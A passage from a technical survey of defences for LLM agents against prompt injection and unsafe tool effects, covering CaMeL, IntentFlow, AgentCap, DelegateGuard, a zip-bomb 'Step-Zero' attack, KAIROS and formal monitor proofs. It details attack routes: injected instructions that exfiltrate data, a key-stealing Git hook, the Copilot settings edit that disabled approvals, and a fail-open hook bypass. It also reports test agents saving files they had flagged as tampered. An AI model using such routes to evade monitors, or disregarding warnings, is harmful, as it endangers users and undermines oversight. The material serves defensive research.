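If a chat message tells the agent to send out a password, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step. The message could still give the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient that comes from an untrusted chat, but it would also refuse Bob's real address when it comes from that chat. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, though they work differently from Hardy's. They record where a value came from and who may read it, and a separate policy decides what may happen to it.

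In later tests, CaMeL stopped most attacks, but the agent failed to complete most tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. On newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 90% of tasks.

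*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Two further attacks succeeded without policies because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which effectively gave the file's author the user's authority. CaMeL's designers consider such requests outside the system's protection, while *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's gaps.

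An agent can also mistake untrusted text for a user's request when another agent passes it on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. The applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model read the whole text as a user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

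The researchers' fix is to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these tests can't show how much the design would help GPT-5.5 against stronger attacks.

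Writing the whole program in advance itself lowers task completion. In a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered it by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, so the reduction may shrink as models improve.

A fixed program also leaves an attacker some influence, because untrusted data can determine which branch it takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking on its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan already allowed for. A policy is little help here, because the coordinates of a click don't reveal what it will do. Branches can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of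 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan whose branch depends on an answer drawn from private notes. The tags follow data but not the choice of branch, so an observer can infer something about the notes from what the agent does next.

### A trusted address that the user didn't ask for

A value can come from a reliable source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent mistakenly takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and the user is allowed to write to the legal team, so checks on the user's permissions and the address's origin would both pass.

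IntentFlow first uses a model to turn the user's request into a record of what the user authorised, such as the action, the recipient and the file. A hand-made directory translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow then compares this record with each tool-call argument that determines whom or what the call reaches, and checks where the argument came from.

The researchers tested this on 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted material, along with 50 harmless tasks.

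| Check | Attacks that ran | Harmless tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Origin only | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| User's intent only | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style check | 0 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The CaMeL-style check is a simple substitute for CaMeL written by Ameur and colleagues. It requires each target to appear word for word in the user's request, so it rejected 16 tasks in which the user had referred to a person or an online service by another name. Its result is therefore better evidence about exact matching than about CaMeL.

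The researchers gave IntentFlow the correct record of each user's intent in this test, so its perfect score measures how well it compares values, not how well a model works out what the user meant. In a separate test on the addresses of online services, a strict version of IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

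In a broader set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded, all by changing content such as an email's subject or a file's text. None of the 134 attacks on a recipient, file path or similar target succeeded. So IntentFlow can keep a message from going to the wrong person, but an attacker may still alter what the message says.

### A separate permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces standing credentials with permission for individual calls. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token. A gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool server. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The recipient must also appear in trusted material, such as the user's request, and not only in text a stranger could have written, such as a transaction record.

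If one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's token covers the same action and resource, but it can't last longer or allow more uses than the first agent's. Within a session, this implements Gallo's rule about shrinking permissions.

With Hardy's capabilities, the customer chooses the output file and hands over the right to use it, whereas AgentCap's engine issues a token for an action that the model has chosen. The token for a bank transfer doesn't name the recipient, so AgentCap relies on a check of where the recipient's details came from to stop a payment to an attacker. That check works only if the policy's author has marked the recipient as protected and labelled the untrusted sources correctly.

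On AgentDojo, AgentCap lowered the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. These losses are much smaller than in the CaMeL reruns, but the comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differed. Some of the attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In the others, the policy had left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and haven't yet tried attackers who adapt to the defence.

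### What a permitted channel can carry

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can leak secrets even when it has only the authority its task requires. The paper's system gives each agent a capability that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but not a wider one, and cancelling a task cancels every capability derived from it.

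In one example, an agent has to format a summary of a confidential contract that contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the agent's capability covers only a reply to the user. But it can't correct a capability that is too broad. When the researchers added one outside address to the capability for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none before.

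In longer tests, agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had details of an undisclosed security flaw and its job included posting a comment that outsiders could read.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if its verdict depends on who is acting, for what purpose, with which data labels, by what operation, to which destination and under whose authority, but not on the content or amount of data. Suppose the monitor allows a harmless comment. Replacing only the comment's text with the secret leaves the monitor's inputs unchanged, so it must allow the new comment too, and anybody who can see that comment can read the secret.

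The proof is short and depends on the labels staying the same. The monitor would refuse if the secret had a label that the capability didn't cover and the agent couldn't remove. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted software assigns the labels, but in one set of attacks the agents declared their own. Better labels still wouldn't prevent every leak in code review, because the reviewer needs the details of the flaw and the capability has to allow them.

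In a related test, a monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, which involved sending confidential data to people entitled to see it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using capabilities to control who can send data where, and adding content checks for destinations that outsiders can read. When they treated every legitimate destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero.

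## What if the check cannot yet tell whether an action is safe?

A monitor can search an outgoing comment for a secret because the text exists before the agent posts it. With other actions, a monitor can get the facts it needs only during the action or after it. An agent may have to open a file to learn what it contains, and a new script may look harmless until something runs it.

### An archive with a false size

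Suppose a developer gives an agent a zip archive from a stranger and asks what is in it. The archive holds compressed files and a table listing each file's name and size. Whoever made the archive also wrote the table, so the sizes may be false. A program has to decompress the files to find their true sizes, and `unzip`, the usual program for this, writes them to disk as it goes.

*Step-Zero Attack* (Qin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this first processing of an unread input "Step Zero". In a Step-Zero attack, the processing itself does the harm, so the input doesn't need to contain any instructions. As with the harness's own preprocessing, this can happen before the model has read any of the content, but here the model requests the operation.

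The test archive held 169 files. Its table of contents listed one file as 64 bytes, but that file unpacked to 8 MiB. The listed total for the whole archive was 3,896 bytes. The researchers also built a harmless twin with the same file names and listed sizes, in which that file really was 64 bytes. They combined seven harnesses with six models and gave each of the 42 pairs only the archive's location. They recorded a breach if the unpacked files took up more than 4 MiB, a limit the prompt didn't mention.

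The agent exceeded the limit in 32 of the 42 pairs, and in 26 of those it did so before any of the archive's content reached the model. None of the twins caused a breach. In 17 cases the agent had listed the archive first, but the listing showed the false size. Every agent that unpacked the archive used `unzip`, and none set a limit on what it could write. Together, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol stayed within the limit in ten of their 14 pairs, usually by reading files from the archive without unpacking it. The other four models exceeded it every time, in all three rounds.

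Writing 8 MiB wouldn't harm a modern computer, so the limit is best understood as a way to detect unbounded unpacking. But the harm grows with the size of the attacker's file. With a 512 MiB file, all seven runs exceeded the limit and wrote a median of 512 MiB. The attack also didn't need a false size, which matters mainly when a defence relies on the listed size. When the table truthfully listed an 8 MiB file, the four less careful models still exceeded the limit in all 28 runs, 12 of them after the agent had read the true size.

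### Why a guard can't separate the archive from its twin

Let *a* be the command the agent is about to run, and *π* the outer fields that the two archives share, here the file names and listed sizes. A guard *G* takes *a* and *π* and returns "allow" or "block", possibly deciding in part at random. Qin and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Before running *a*, the agent has at most the archive's location and *π*. These are the same for both archives, so the agent is equally likely to choose any given command.
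2. *G* therefore receives the same inputs with the same probabilities.
3. So *Pr*(*G* blocks the harmful archive) = *Pr*(*G* blocks the twin).

A guard that always stops the harmful archive must also always stop the harmless one. The same is true of a person who reads the command and the listing before deciding whether to approve it. A check on the model's context receives different information, but usually too late, because in most of the breaches the unpacked files exceeded the limit before any content reached the model. The remaining ways to prevent the harm are to withhold the command or limit what it can write.

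The argument applies only to guards that read only the fields the two archives share. The test archive had a second header, next to the compressed data, with the true size, so a more thorough guard could have distinguished it from the other archive. The researchers therefore built another pair with identical headers, checksums and total lengths. A guard can tell these two apart only by decompressing them.

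### Counting bytes while unpacking

A program can decompress a file without saving it. The Step-Zero Safe Protocol replaces ordinary unpacking with two operations. *Peek* decompresses each file, counts the bytes and discards them, stopping if the count passes the limit. *Extract* writes the files to a private folder while counting, and refuses as soon as the next piece would exceed the limit. It moves the files into the project only if they all fit. Extract counts the same bytes it writes, so the archive can't change between the check and the use.

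Agents given a bounded tool alongside the normal shell called it in only 5 of 28 runs. They used an ordinary unpacking program in all 28 and exceeded the limit every time. When the researchers installed the gate in place of `unzip`, none of 28 runs exceeded the limit.

The gate didn't seem to make the agents less useful. When asked to unpack the project and run its tests, they completed the task in 25 of 28 runs with the gate and 23 without it, and stayed within the limit in all 28 gated runs. But the gate provides no files when it refuses an archive, so the agents probably got them another way. In the earlier test, 15 of 28 agents tried another method after a refusal, nearly always Python's `zipfile` library. That happened to be safe because `zipfile` stops at the listed size, but it would not have been safe if the archive had listed a huge file's true size.

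For the test with the fully matching pair, the researchers closed that route by putting the gate in front of `zipfile` too. A check that relied on the headers failed in all 28 runs, while the byte-counting gate failed in one. In that run, the harness called `unzip` by its full path, and the gate had replaced only the short name. A gate in the harness's own tools or a disk quota beneath the agent would be harder to avoid. A simulated quota stopped every harmful archive at about 4.5 MiB or less but left half-unpacked files behind.

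The gate takes 58 milliseconds to unpack a harmless archive, compared with 6 for `unzip`, but the delay is negligible next to the time a model call takes. The gate applies the limit to each command separately, so two commands could together exceed it. Preventing that would require keeping a running total across commands.

Qin and colleagues also tested a check that gives a verdict but doesn't enforce it. When an agent downloaded a file, the tool reported that the file's fingerprint didn't match the expected one, but still let the agent save it. One agent in 28 recomputed the fingerprints, described the file as a swapped payload and saved it under the expected name anyway, as a reference copy. Agents were much less careful in a test where the user had asked for the file and the tool gave no warning. They saved a mismatched attachment in 27 of 28 runs, including 12 in which they had first pointed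 out the mismatch.

### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

The contents of an archive exist before anyone unpacks it, so a careful enough procedure can find them in time. A verdict is harder to reach when it depends on what the agent does next. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that observes a program's steps, and can only let each one proceed or halt the program, can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens.

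The defining feature of a safety property is that once a run has broken it, no later step can repair the damage. Let *P(σ)* be true if the sequence of steps *σ* obeys the rule. Then *P* is a safety property when:

*If P(σ) is false, then σ begins with some finite sequence σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every τ that begins with σ′.*

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether a read has happened. Here is how it would handle one run:

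| Step | Action | Has the program read a file? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a message | No | Allow |
| 2 | Read a file | Yes | Allow |
| 3 | Do a calculation | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | Send a message | Yes | Halt |

The monitor needs no information about the future, because sending the second message would break the rule whatever happened afterwards. By contrast, "every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property. A customer who is still waiting could always get the service later, so there is no step at which the monitor should halt the run, and halting it would guarantee that the customer never got the service.

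Rules about information flow are outside this class for another reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs, and this one would stop an agent from reading a report and emailing a summary to the person who asked for it.

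### Monitors that can suppress and insert actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more options. An edit automaton can halt a program, suppress one of its actions, or insert a new one. The resulting actions should obey the rule, and any run that was already acceptable should keep its meaning.

In one example, customers in a market must pay for the apples they take. Suppose a program takes three apples and the monitor can only allow the action or halt the program. If it allows the action, the program may never pay, and if it halts the program, it may prevent an honest purchase. An edit automaton can instead suppress the action and wait. If the program then pays for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

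The same method works for any rule about individual runs that end, provided the monitor can check the rule. The monitor suppresses every action until the sequence so far is acceptable, then puts them back. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) later extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can still enforce more than safety properties on such programs, but the guarantee no longer covers every rule.

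This power depends on the program being able to continue while its actions wait. If each action must go out before the program can take the next step, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts what the program can do. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs usually work this way because they need an action to return a value. Agents often do too, since an agent can't summarise a web page while the monitor is holding the request for it.

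*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) studies monitors for programs in which every action must return a result. Even with this requirement, the monitors can enforce all safety properties and some other rules.

### Holding an agent's effects at the boundary

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of suppressing actions and releasing them later, and applies it to coding agents. In its main example, an agent setting up a project for Alice follows a guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a Git hook, a script that Git will run before each commit. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. But if the monitor allows this hook and then catches it stealing Alice's key, the hook is still in the project.

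KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can affect the project or the outside world only through a file channel, a network channel and the user's terminal. The monitor runs on the host machine, outside the agent's reach. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so neither can avoid it.

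The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each effect, the monitor does one of three things:

- It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and any sensitive data may go to that destination.
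- It defers the effect in all other cases.

Deferred file changes go into a staging layer. The agent works with a combined view in which the changes appear to have been made, but the real project folder stays as it was. In the example, the agent makes a commit, which runs the staged hook. The hook tries to send Alice's key to the attacker, and the monitor blocks the attempt.

A decision oracle then judges the deferred hook. The oracle can be a person, though in the tests it was a separate language model without tools. It gets the user's task, the policy, the sequence of events and the untrusted text behind the effect. If it approves, KAIROS commits the staged changes to the real folder. Here the oracle has evidence of an attempted theft, so it rejects the hook, which KAIROS then discards. The oracle can release only what the monitor has deferred. A failed or unreadable answer counts as a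 refusal.

Discarding the files doesn't remove the action from the model's context, so KAIROS tells the agent that the effect didn't happen and that it should continue with the rest of the task.

### When the agent needs a reply

Network requests have no equivalent of the staging layer, because a request can't be taken back once sent. If a request changes something on a server, KAIROS can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply. For example, an agent that posts a status update may need only a sign that the post succeeded. KAIROS sends the held request if the oracle later approves it.

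KAIROS doesn't hold requests to fetch a page, because the agent needs the actual page. If the policy doesn't determine whether to allow a request, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out, using only the evidence available by then. For these requests, KAIROS works like a monitor that can only allow or refuse.

The prototype assumes that agents need real replies only when they fetch something. This is only roughly true, since an agent that places an order may need the order number for its next step. The waiting period can also be short, because the prototype holds only one group of effects at a time. The oracle has to decide early if another effect needs holding or the agent makes a request that would change something outside. It must also decide before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine.

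### What holding gains and costs

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle, KAIROS reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed with no defence. A stricter version that refused every action the policy didn't clear was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of tasks, about half as many.

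The comparison doesn't show how much of this benefit comes from waiting. The strict version removed both the delay and the oracle, so an oracle that decided immediately might have done nearly as well. Hempel and colleagues also point out that no existing benchmark includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps. Cases like the Git hook, where waiting should help most, are therefore untested.

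These benchmarks simulate their tools, so they did not test a virtual machine boundary. The researchers connected the simulated tools directly to the monitor, which gave the policy the name and arguments of each call. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and requests, and would probably have to defer more often. The attack results are evidence about the policy and the oracle, but the claim that no action bypasses the monitor rests on the design.

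The drawback of holding was clearer on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. KAIROS cut successful attacks to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often depended on a held effect that hadn't happened yet.

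On another benchmark, where an attacker repeatedly rewrote the injected text, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, down from 52.4%. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as authorised. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew how the oracle works might do better.

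The delays at the real boundary were small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 per network request. Calls to the oracle made the models process 17.7% more text in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack.

### Bound, hold or refuse

A designer can respond to missing information by refusing the action, limiting it or delaying its effect. The best choice depends on the kind of harm the action could do.

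| Response | Where it works | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the operation | The harm grows with something measurable, such as disk space | Large legitimate jobs hit the limit | A small action can do serious harm |
| Hold the effect | The agent can continue with a staged copy or a stand-in reply | Later steps may depend on something that never happens | The agent needs a real reply, or the staging itself does harm |
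| Refuse | The action hasn't happened yet | Legitimate work stops | Failing to act is itself harmful |

The harmful archive and the Git hook need different responses. A byte limit wouldn't stop the hook, which may be only a few lines long. Holding wouldn't be enough for the archive, because the unpacked files would still take up disk space in the staging layer. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks on availability, such as filling a disk, from the scope of KAIROS. The Step-Zero protocol avoids the problem by combining a limit with staging.

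Refusal is the safest response when an action could do irreversible harm and nobody can limit or hold it. The strict version of KAIROS shows why refusal is a poor default for other actions. Sometimes the agent can also choose a safer operation that gives the same answer. When Qin and colleagues asked agents only to read one setting from the archive, all 28 runs succeeded and only two exceeded the limit.

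### Where none of them works

All three responses can fail when the harm comes from not acting in time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must get a delivery within three minutes, because it can't stop the clock and can only record the violation. Similarly, if an agent has to renew a website's security certificate by midnight, refusing or holding the renewal could take the site offline.

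Data that has already left is a harder case. Suppose an agent fetches a page from a web address that seems harmless but has a customer's details in it. The request discloses the details as soon as it goes out, and the agent can't get the page without sending it. If evidence an hour later shows that an attacker owns the address, it is too late for the check to hold or refuse the request. Limiting the size of requests wouldn't have helped much either, since a password is only a few characters long.

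KAIROS routinely has this problem on one channel, the agent's connection to its model. The model usually runs on another company's servers, so the monitor logs the traffic to that company but lets all of it through. Hempel and colleagues assume the company doesn't cooperate with the attacker. Running the model inside the virtual machine would make that assumption unnecessary.

An operator can replace a leaked password or key, but not a customer's leaked medical history. For data like the medical history, the operator has to decide in advance whether the agent may read it and which addresses the agent may contact afterwards.

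## What must hold for a check to be unavoidable, and how is that tested?

A list of permitted addresses protects a medical history only if the agent can't send data without going through the check that applies the list. Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor state this in general terms. Agents have failed in more specific ways, most of which violate one of seven conditions that a tester can check in the session record.

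### Seven invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout every run. These seven apply to a trace, which lists everything that happened in a session in order. For each protected effect *f*:

- *t(f)* is the moment *f* takes effect, and *t(v)* is the moment the check gives its verdict on *f*.
- *v(f)* is that verdict, which can be "allow", "deny" or "none".
- *seen(f)* is the action the check examined, and *done(f)* is the action the system carried out.
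- *facts(f, t)* is the state, at time *t*, of everything the verdict relied on.
- *(o, r)* is the right that *f* uses, to perform operation *o* on resource *r*.
- *R* is the party whose request led to *f*, and *Priv(R)* is that party's set of permissions.
- *K* is the check's own code, settings and policy.

| Invariant | Condition | A failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No effect shaped by untrusted input precedes its verdict | *t(v)* < *t(f)* | A project's tool server starts while the trust dialog is unanswered |
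| Every path to a protected effect crosses an enforcement point | Before *t(f)*, the path to *f* has an event at which the system can withhold *f* | A permitted script deletes files by itself |
| The system executes what the check examined | *seen(f)* = *done(f)* | The harness approves one set of arguments and runs another |
| The facts behind the verdict still hold at the effect | *facts(f, t(v))* = *facts(f, t(f))* | A file name comes to mean another file |
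| The verdict concerns the requester's authority | *(o, r)* ∈ *Priv(R)* | A stranger's email makes the agent spend the user's money |
| The checked party can't write the check's code, settings or policy | No write by that party has a target in *K* | An agent turns off its own approval prompts |
| No verdict means no effect | *f* occurs only if *v(f)* = allow | A guardrail crashes and the run continues |

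The condition about facts holds automatically if the check and the effect happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise, something must keep the facts from changing between the two.

A trace doesn't directly show whether untrusted input shaped an effect, so a cautious tester assumes it shaped everything after the first untrusted read. A trace of permitted actions also can't show that an enforcement point would have stopped a forbidden one. To find out, the tester has to attempt a forbidden action, as Toyoda and colleagues' script did before each replay.

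### What a proof can establish

Tests cover only the runs that somebody tries. A proof can cover every run, but only of the system as the proof describes it.

In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor and reads the same kinds of text, but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice also contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000. If the agent obeys that instruction, it makes two payments. No invoice could make the reference agent pay twice, so this agent lacks what Dongol calls relative integrity.

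For a run *τ*, let *T(τ)* be the list of its trusted inputs and *TE(τ)* the list of its trusted inputs and effects in the order they occurred. An agent has relative integrity when, for all its runs *τ₁* and *τ₂*:

*If T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂), then the reference agent has runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁) and TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂).*

Each reference run must also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The "if" part selects pairs of runs in which something other than the trusted inputs, usually an attacker's text, changed what the agent did.

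An invoice with an instruction to change the payee to Mallory passes this test, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the payee field contained that name. A system with relative integrity therefore still needs to check authority. Dongol would have the plan itself include a rule about whom the agent may pay.

Dongol proves that a lock on the agent's tools gives relative integrity, provided that the monitor withdraws every tool that injected text could make the agent call by the time of the first untrusted read, and that nothing restores those tools until the model starts a fresh session. The proof matches the agent step by step with a reference agent. When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor denies the request and nothing changes, so the reference agent matches that step by doing nothing. The result holds no matter how readily the model follows injected instructions.

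The guarantee depends on when the agent locks its tools. It fails if the agent locks them after reading an email but before reading a secret, because the agent can follow an injected instruction before the lock takes effect. It also fails if the agent runs in a loop and unlocks its tools for the next round while the old email is still in its context.

A restriction is also useless if the agent can undo it. In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent needed the user's approval to run terminal commands but not to edit project files (CVE-2025-53773). A setting in one of those files could turn off every confirmation, so injected text could make the agent change the setting and then run a command. Withdrawing permission for commands after an untrusted read wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have restored it with an edit it was allowed to make. One fix is to require approval before the agent edits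 such settings, as Visual Studio Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, now does.

Locking tools can also stop legitimate work. An agent has to read a bill before paying it, so a lock on payments blocks legitimate payments as well as theft. A list of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill, but an attacker could still get it to pay a listed biller twice.

An agent can pass this test and a similar one for leaks and still be unsafe. In Dongol's example, a support desk uses a model to decide whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker's email gets the model to accept it, and the agent sends out the order details. An honest customer would have received the same reply, so relative integrity holds, but the attacker's one email works against every customer. In recorded rounds of Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard accounts with prompts, a single 18-character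 input got past 43 defences. Dongol chose those 43 because the input had got past them, so the number isn't a success rate. The support desk fails a stronger property, relative robustness, but satisfies it once ordinary code compares the credentials.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves properties of code that checks real calls. Agenra's core runs many of the same Lean functions its proofs cover, whereas Santos-Grueiro's proofs about approvals concerned a mathematical model.

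In the main example, an agent has to send Alice a summary of the public parts of a private report, once. The agent refers to stored values by handle, so it can't submit the private report under the summary's name. The core looks up each value and checks its classification and which operation produced it. It then compares the recipient with the address from a designated directory and confirms that the user's and the application's permissions each have a use left. The core deducts those uses and uses up any one-time approval before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts.

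One theorem is that every protected call that runs has passed the policy and used up an approval issued earlier in the same task for exactly that operation and those arguments. This covers the invariants about order, exact execution and missing verdicts. But the theorem's premises include complete mediation, which means that every protected call reaches the core. If the surrounding software logs Agenra's refusal as an error and runs the tool anyway, the email still goes out, even though the theorems about the core remain true.

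| Proved | Assumed about the deployment |
|---|---|
| Agenra: each protected call uses up one approval for exactly that call | Every protected call reaches the core, calls run one at a time, and only trusted code issues approvals |
| Agenra: an argument came from the operation that the policy names | Tools declare every input they use, and the named operation does what it claims |
| Agenra: nothing derived from a confidential source goes out except through a trusted release step | Source labels are correct, and the release step really removes the secrets |
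| Dongol: with the tools locked in time, injected text causes no sequence of effects that the reference agent couldn't produce | The plan is fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, and every request passes the monitor |

Agenra also depends on Lean's compiler and the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core being correct. Dongol's assumption about the plan is strong for coding agents, which usually choose each step after reading the result of the last. Dongol models the Copilot attack by treating the steps the agent would have taken without the injection as its plan.

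A proof can't supply a rule that the policy's author forgot. Agenra's original report policy didn't require the email's text to come from the step that removes private fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from earlier trials with live agents, this policy allowed five calls with text from another source. An added rule rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate ways to order the task's steps.

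Widening a permission can also block actions that the policy used to allow. Suppose one permission covers deleting file B once, and the next covers deleting file A once. If someone widens the first to cover A as well, deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can then no longer delete B but can delete A again. Agenra can check whether a revision preserves existing workflows. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. But a revision that preserves workflows isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising Alice's email limit from one to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

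### How Linux developers looked for missing checks

Both sets of proofs assume that every protected action reaches the check. Linux developers had to test that assumption when they added Linux Security Modules, a framework that calls a security check just before the kernel uses an object such as a file. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) looked for operations that these calls, known as hooks, did not cover. They labelled each object "unchecked" when the kernel first obtained it and "checked" once it had passed a hook's check. They then used an analysis tool to search the source code for paths by which an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation.

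One such path involved file locking. The hook approved the file that a descriptor referred to, but a later function looked up the descriptor again and locked whatever file it found. In between, another thread could make the descriptor refer to a different file. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, though the search that found it was for missing checks.

Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005), in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*, computed where the hooks should go. Their tool identified the sensitive operations each kernel function performs and the operations each hook authorises, then matched the two. Both methods rely on people to specify what is sensitive. A similar analysis of a harness could show whether every tool call passes through the permission code, but not what a permitted shell command does next.

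### One policy in four places

Even when every path has a check, the checks may apply the same policy differently. Shaw (2026) tested this in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* using Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept an agent's actions in a wrapper around each tool, a gateway in front of a tool server, a network proxy, or a coding agent's hook. All four send a description of the action to the same policy service and apply its answer.

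Shaw ran 1,540 test cases and compared the other three positions with the wrapper wherever they could handle the same case. The decision, the reasons and the audit record matched in all 1,865 comparisons. In five further cases, the hook produced no decision.

Each of the five cases contained a whole number, positive or negative, with a magnitude of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Many programs can't represent every whole number that large exactly. In one case, the policy limited a search to 100 results, and the test call requested 10³⁰. The other positions sent the call to the policy service, which denied it. The hook first measured the call's size with a code library that rejects such numbers. It treated the library's error as meaning the call was too long, and stopped without consulting the policy.

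When a call included one very large number, the hook refused it in a fail-closed session but left no record of a decision. In a fail-open session, the hook gave no verdict and only added one to a counter of missing records, so the coding agent's own permission rules determined whether the call ran. Fail-open was the default even for roles that were supposed to enforce Oathpost's policy, so an agent could use such a call to escape it. Shaw demonstrated this on the hook alone, with a stand-in policy service and no real coding agent.

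The agreement also covers less than the total suggests. The hook couldn't carry 77% of the cases and the gateway couldn't carry 78%, mostly because of how the tests had configured them. If the gateway doesn't report where a call is going, the policy treats a rule about destinations as not applicable and allows the call, so in practice an operator could write a list of permitted addresses that never blocks anything.

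Shaw also deliberately broke the gateway, the proxy and the hook to see whether the tests would detect the faults. In 217 cases, one of them dropped the call's arguments before consulting the policy. The decision stayed the same in 97 of these, and the tests caught the fault only because they also compared the request with the original call. A tester who compares only the decisions would miss such a fault until the policy depended on a missing argument.

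### Switching protections on and off

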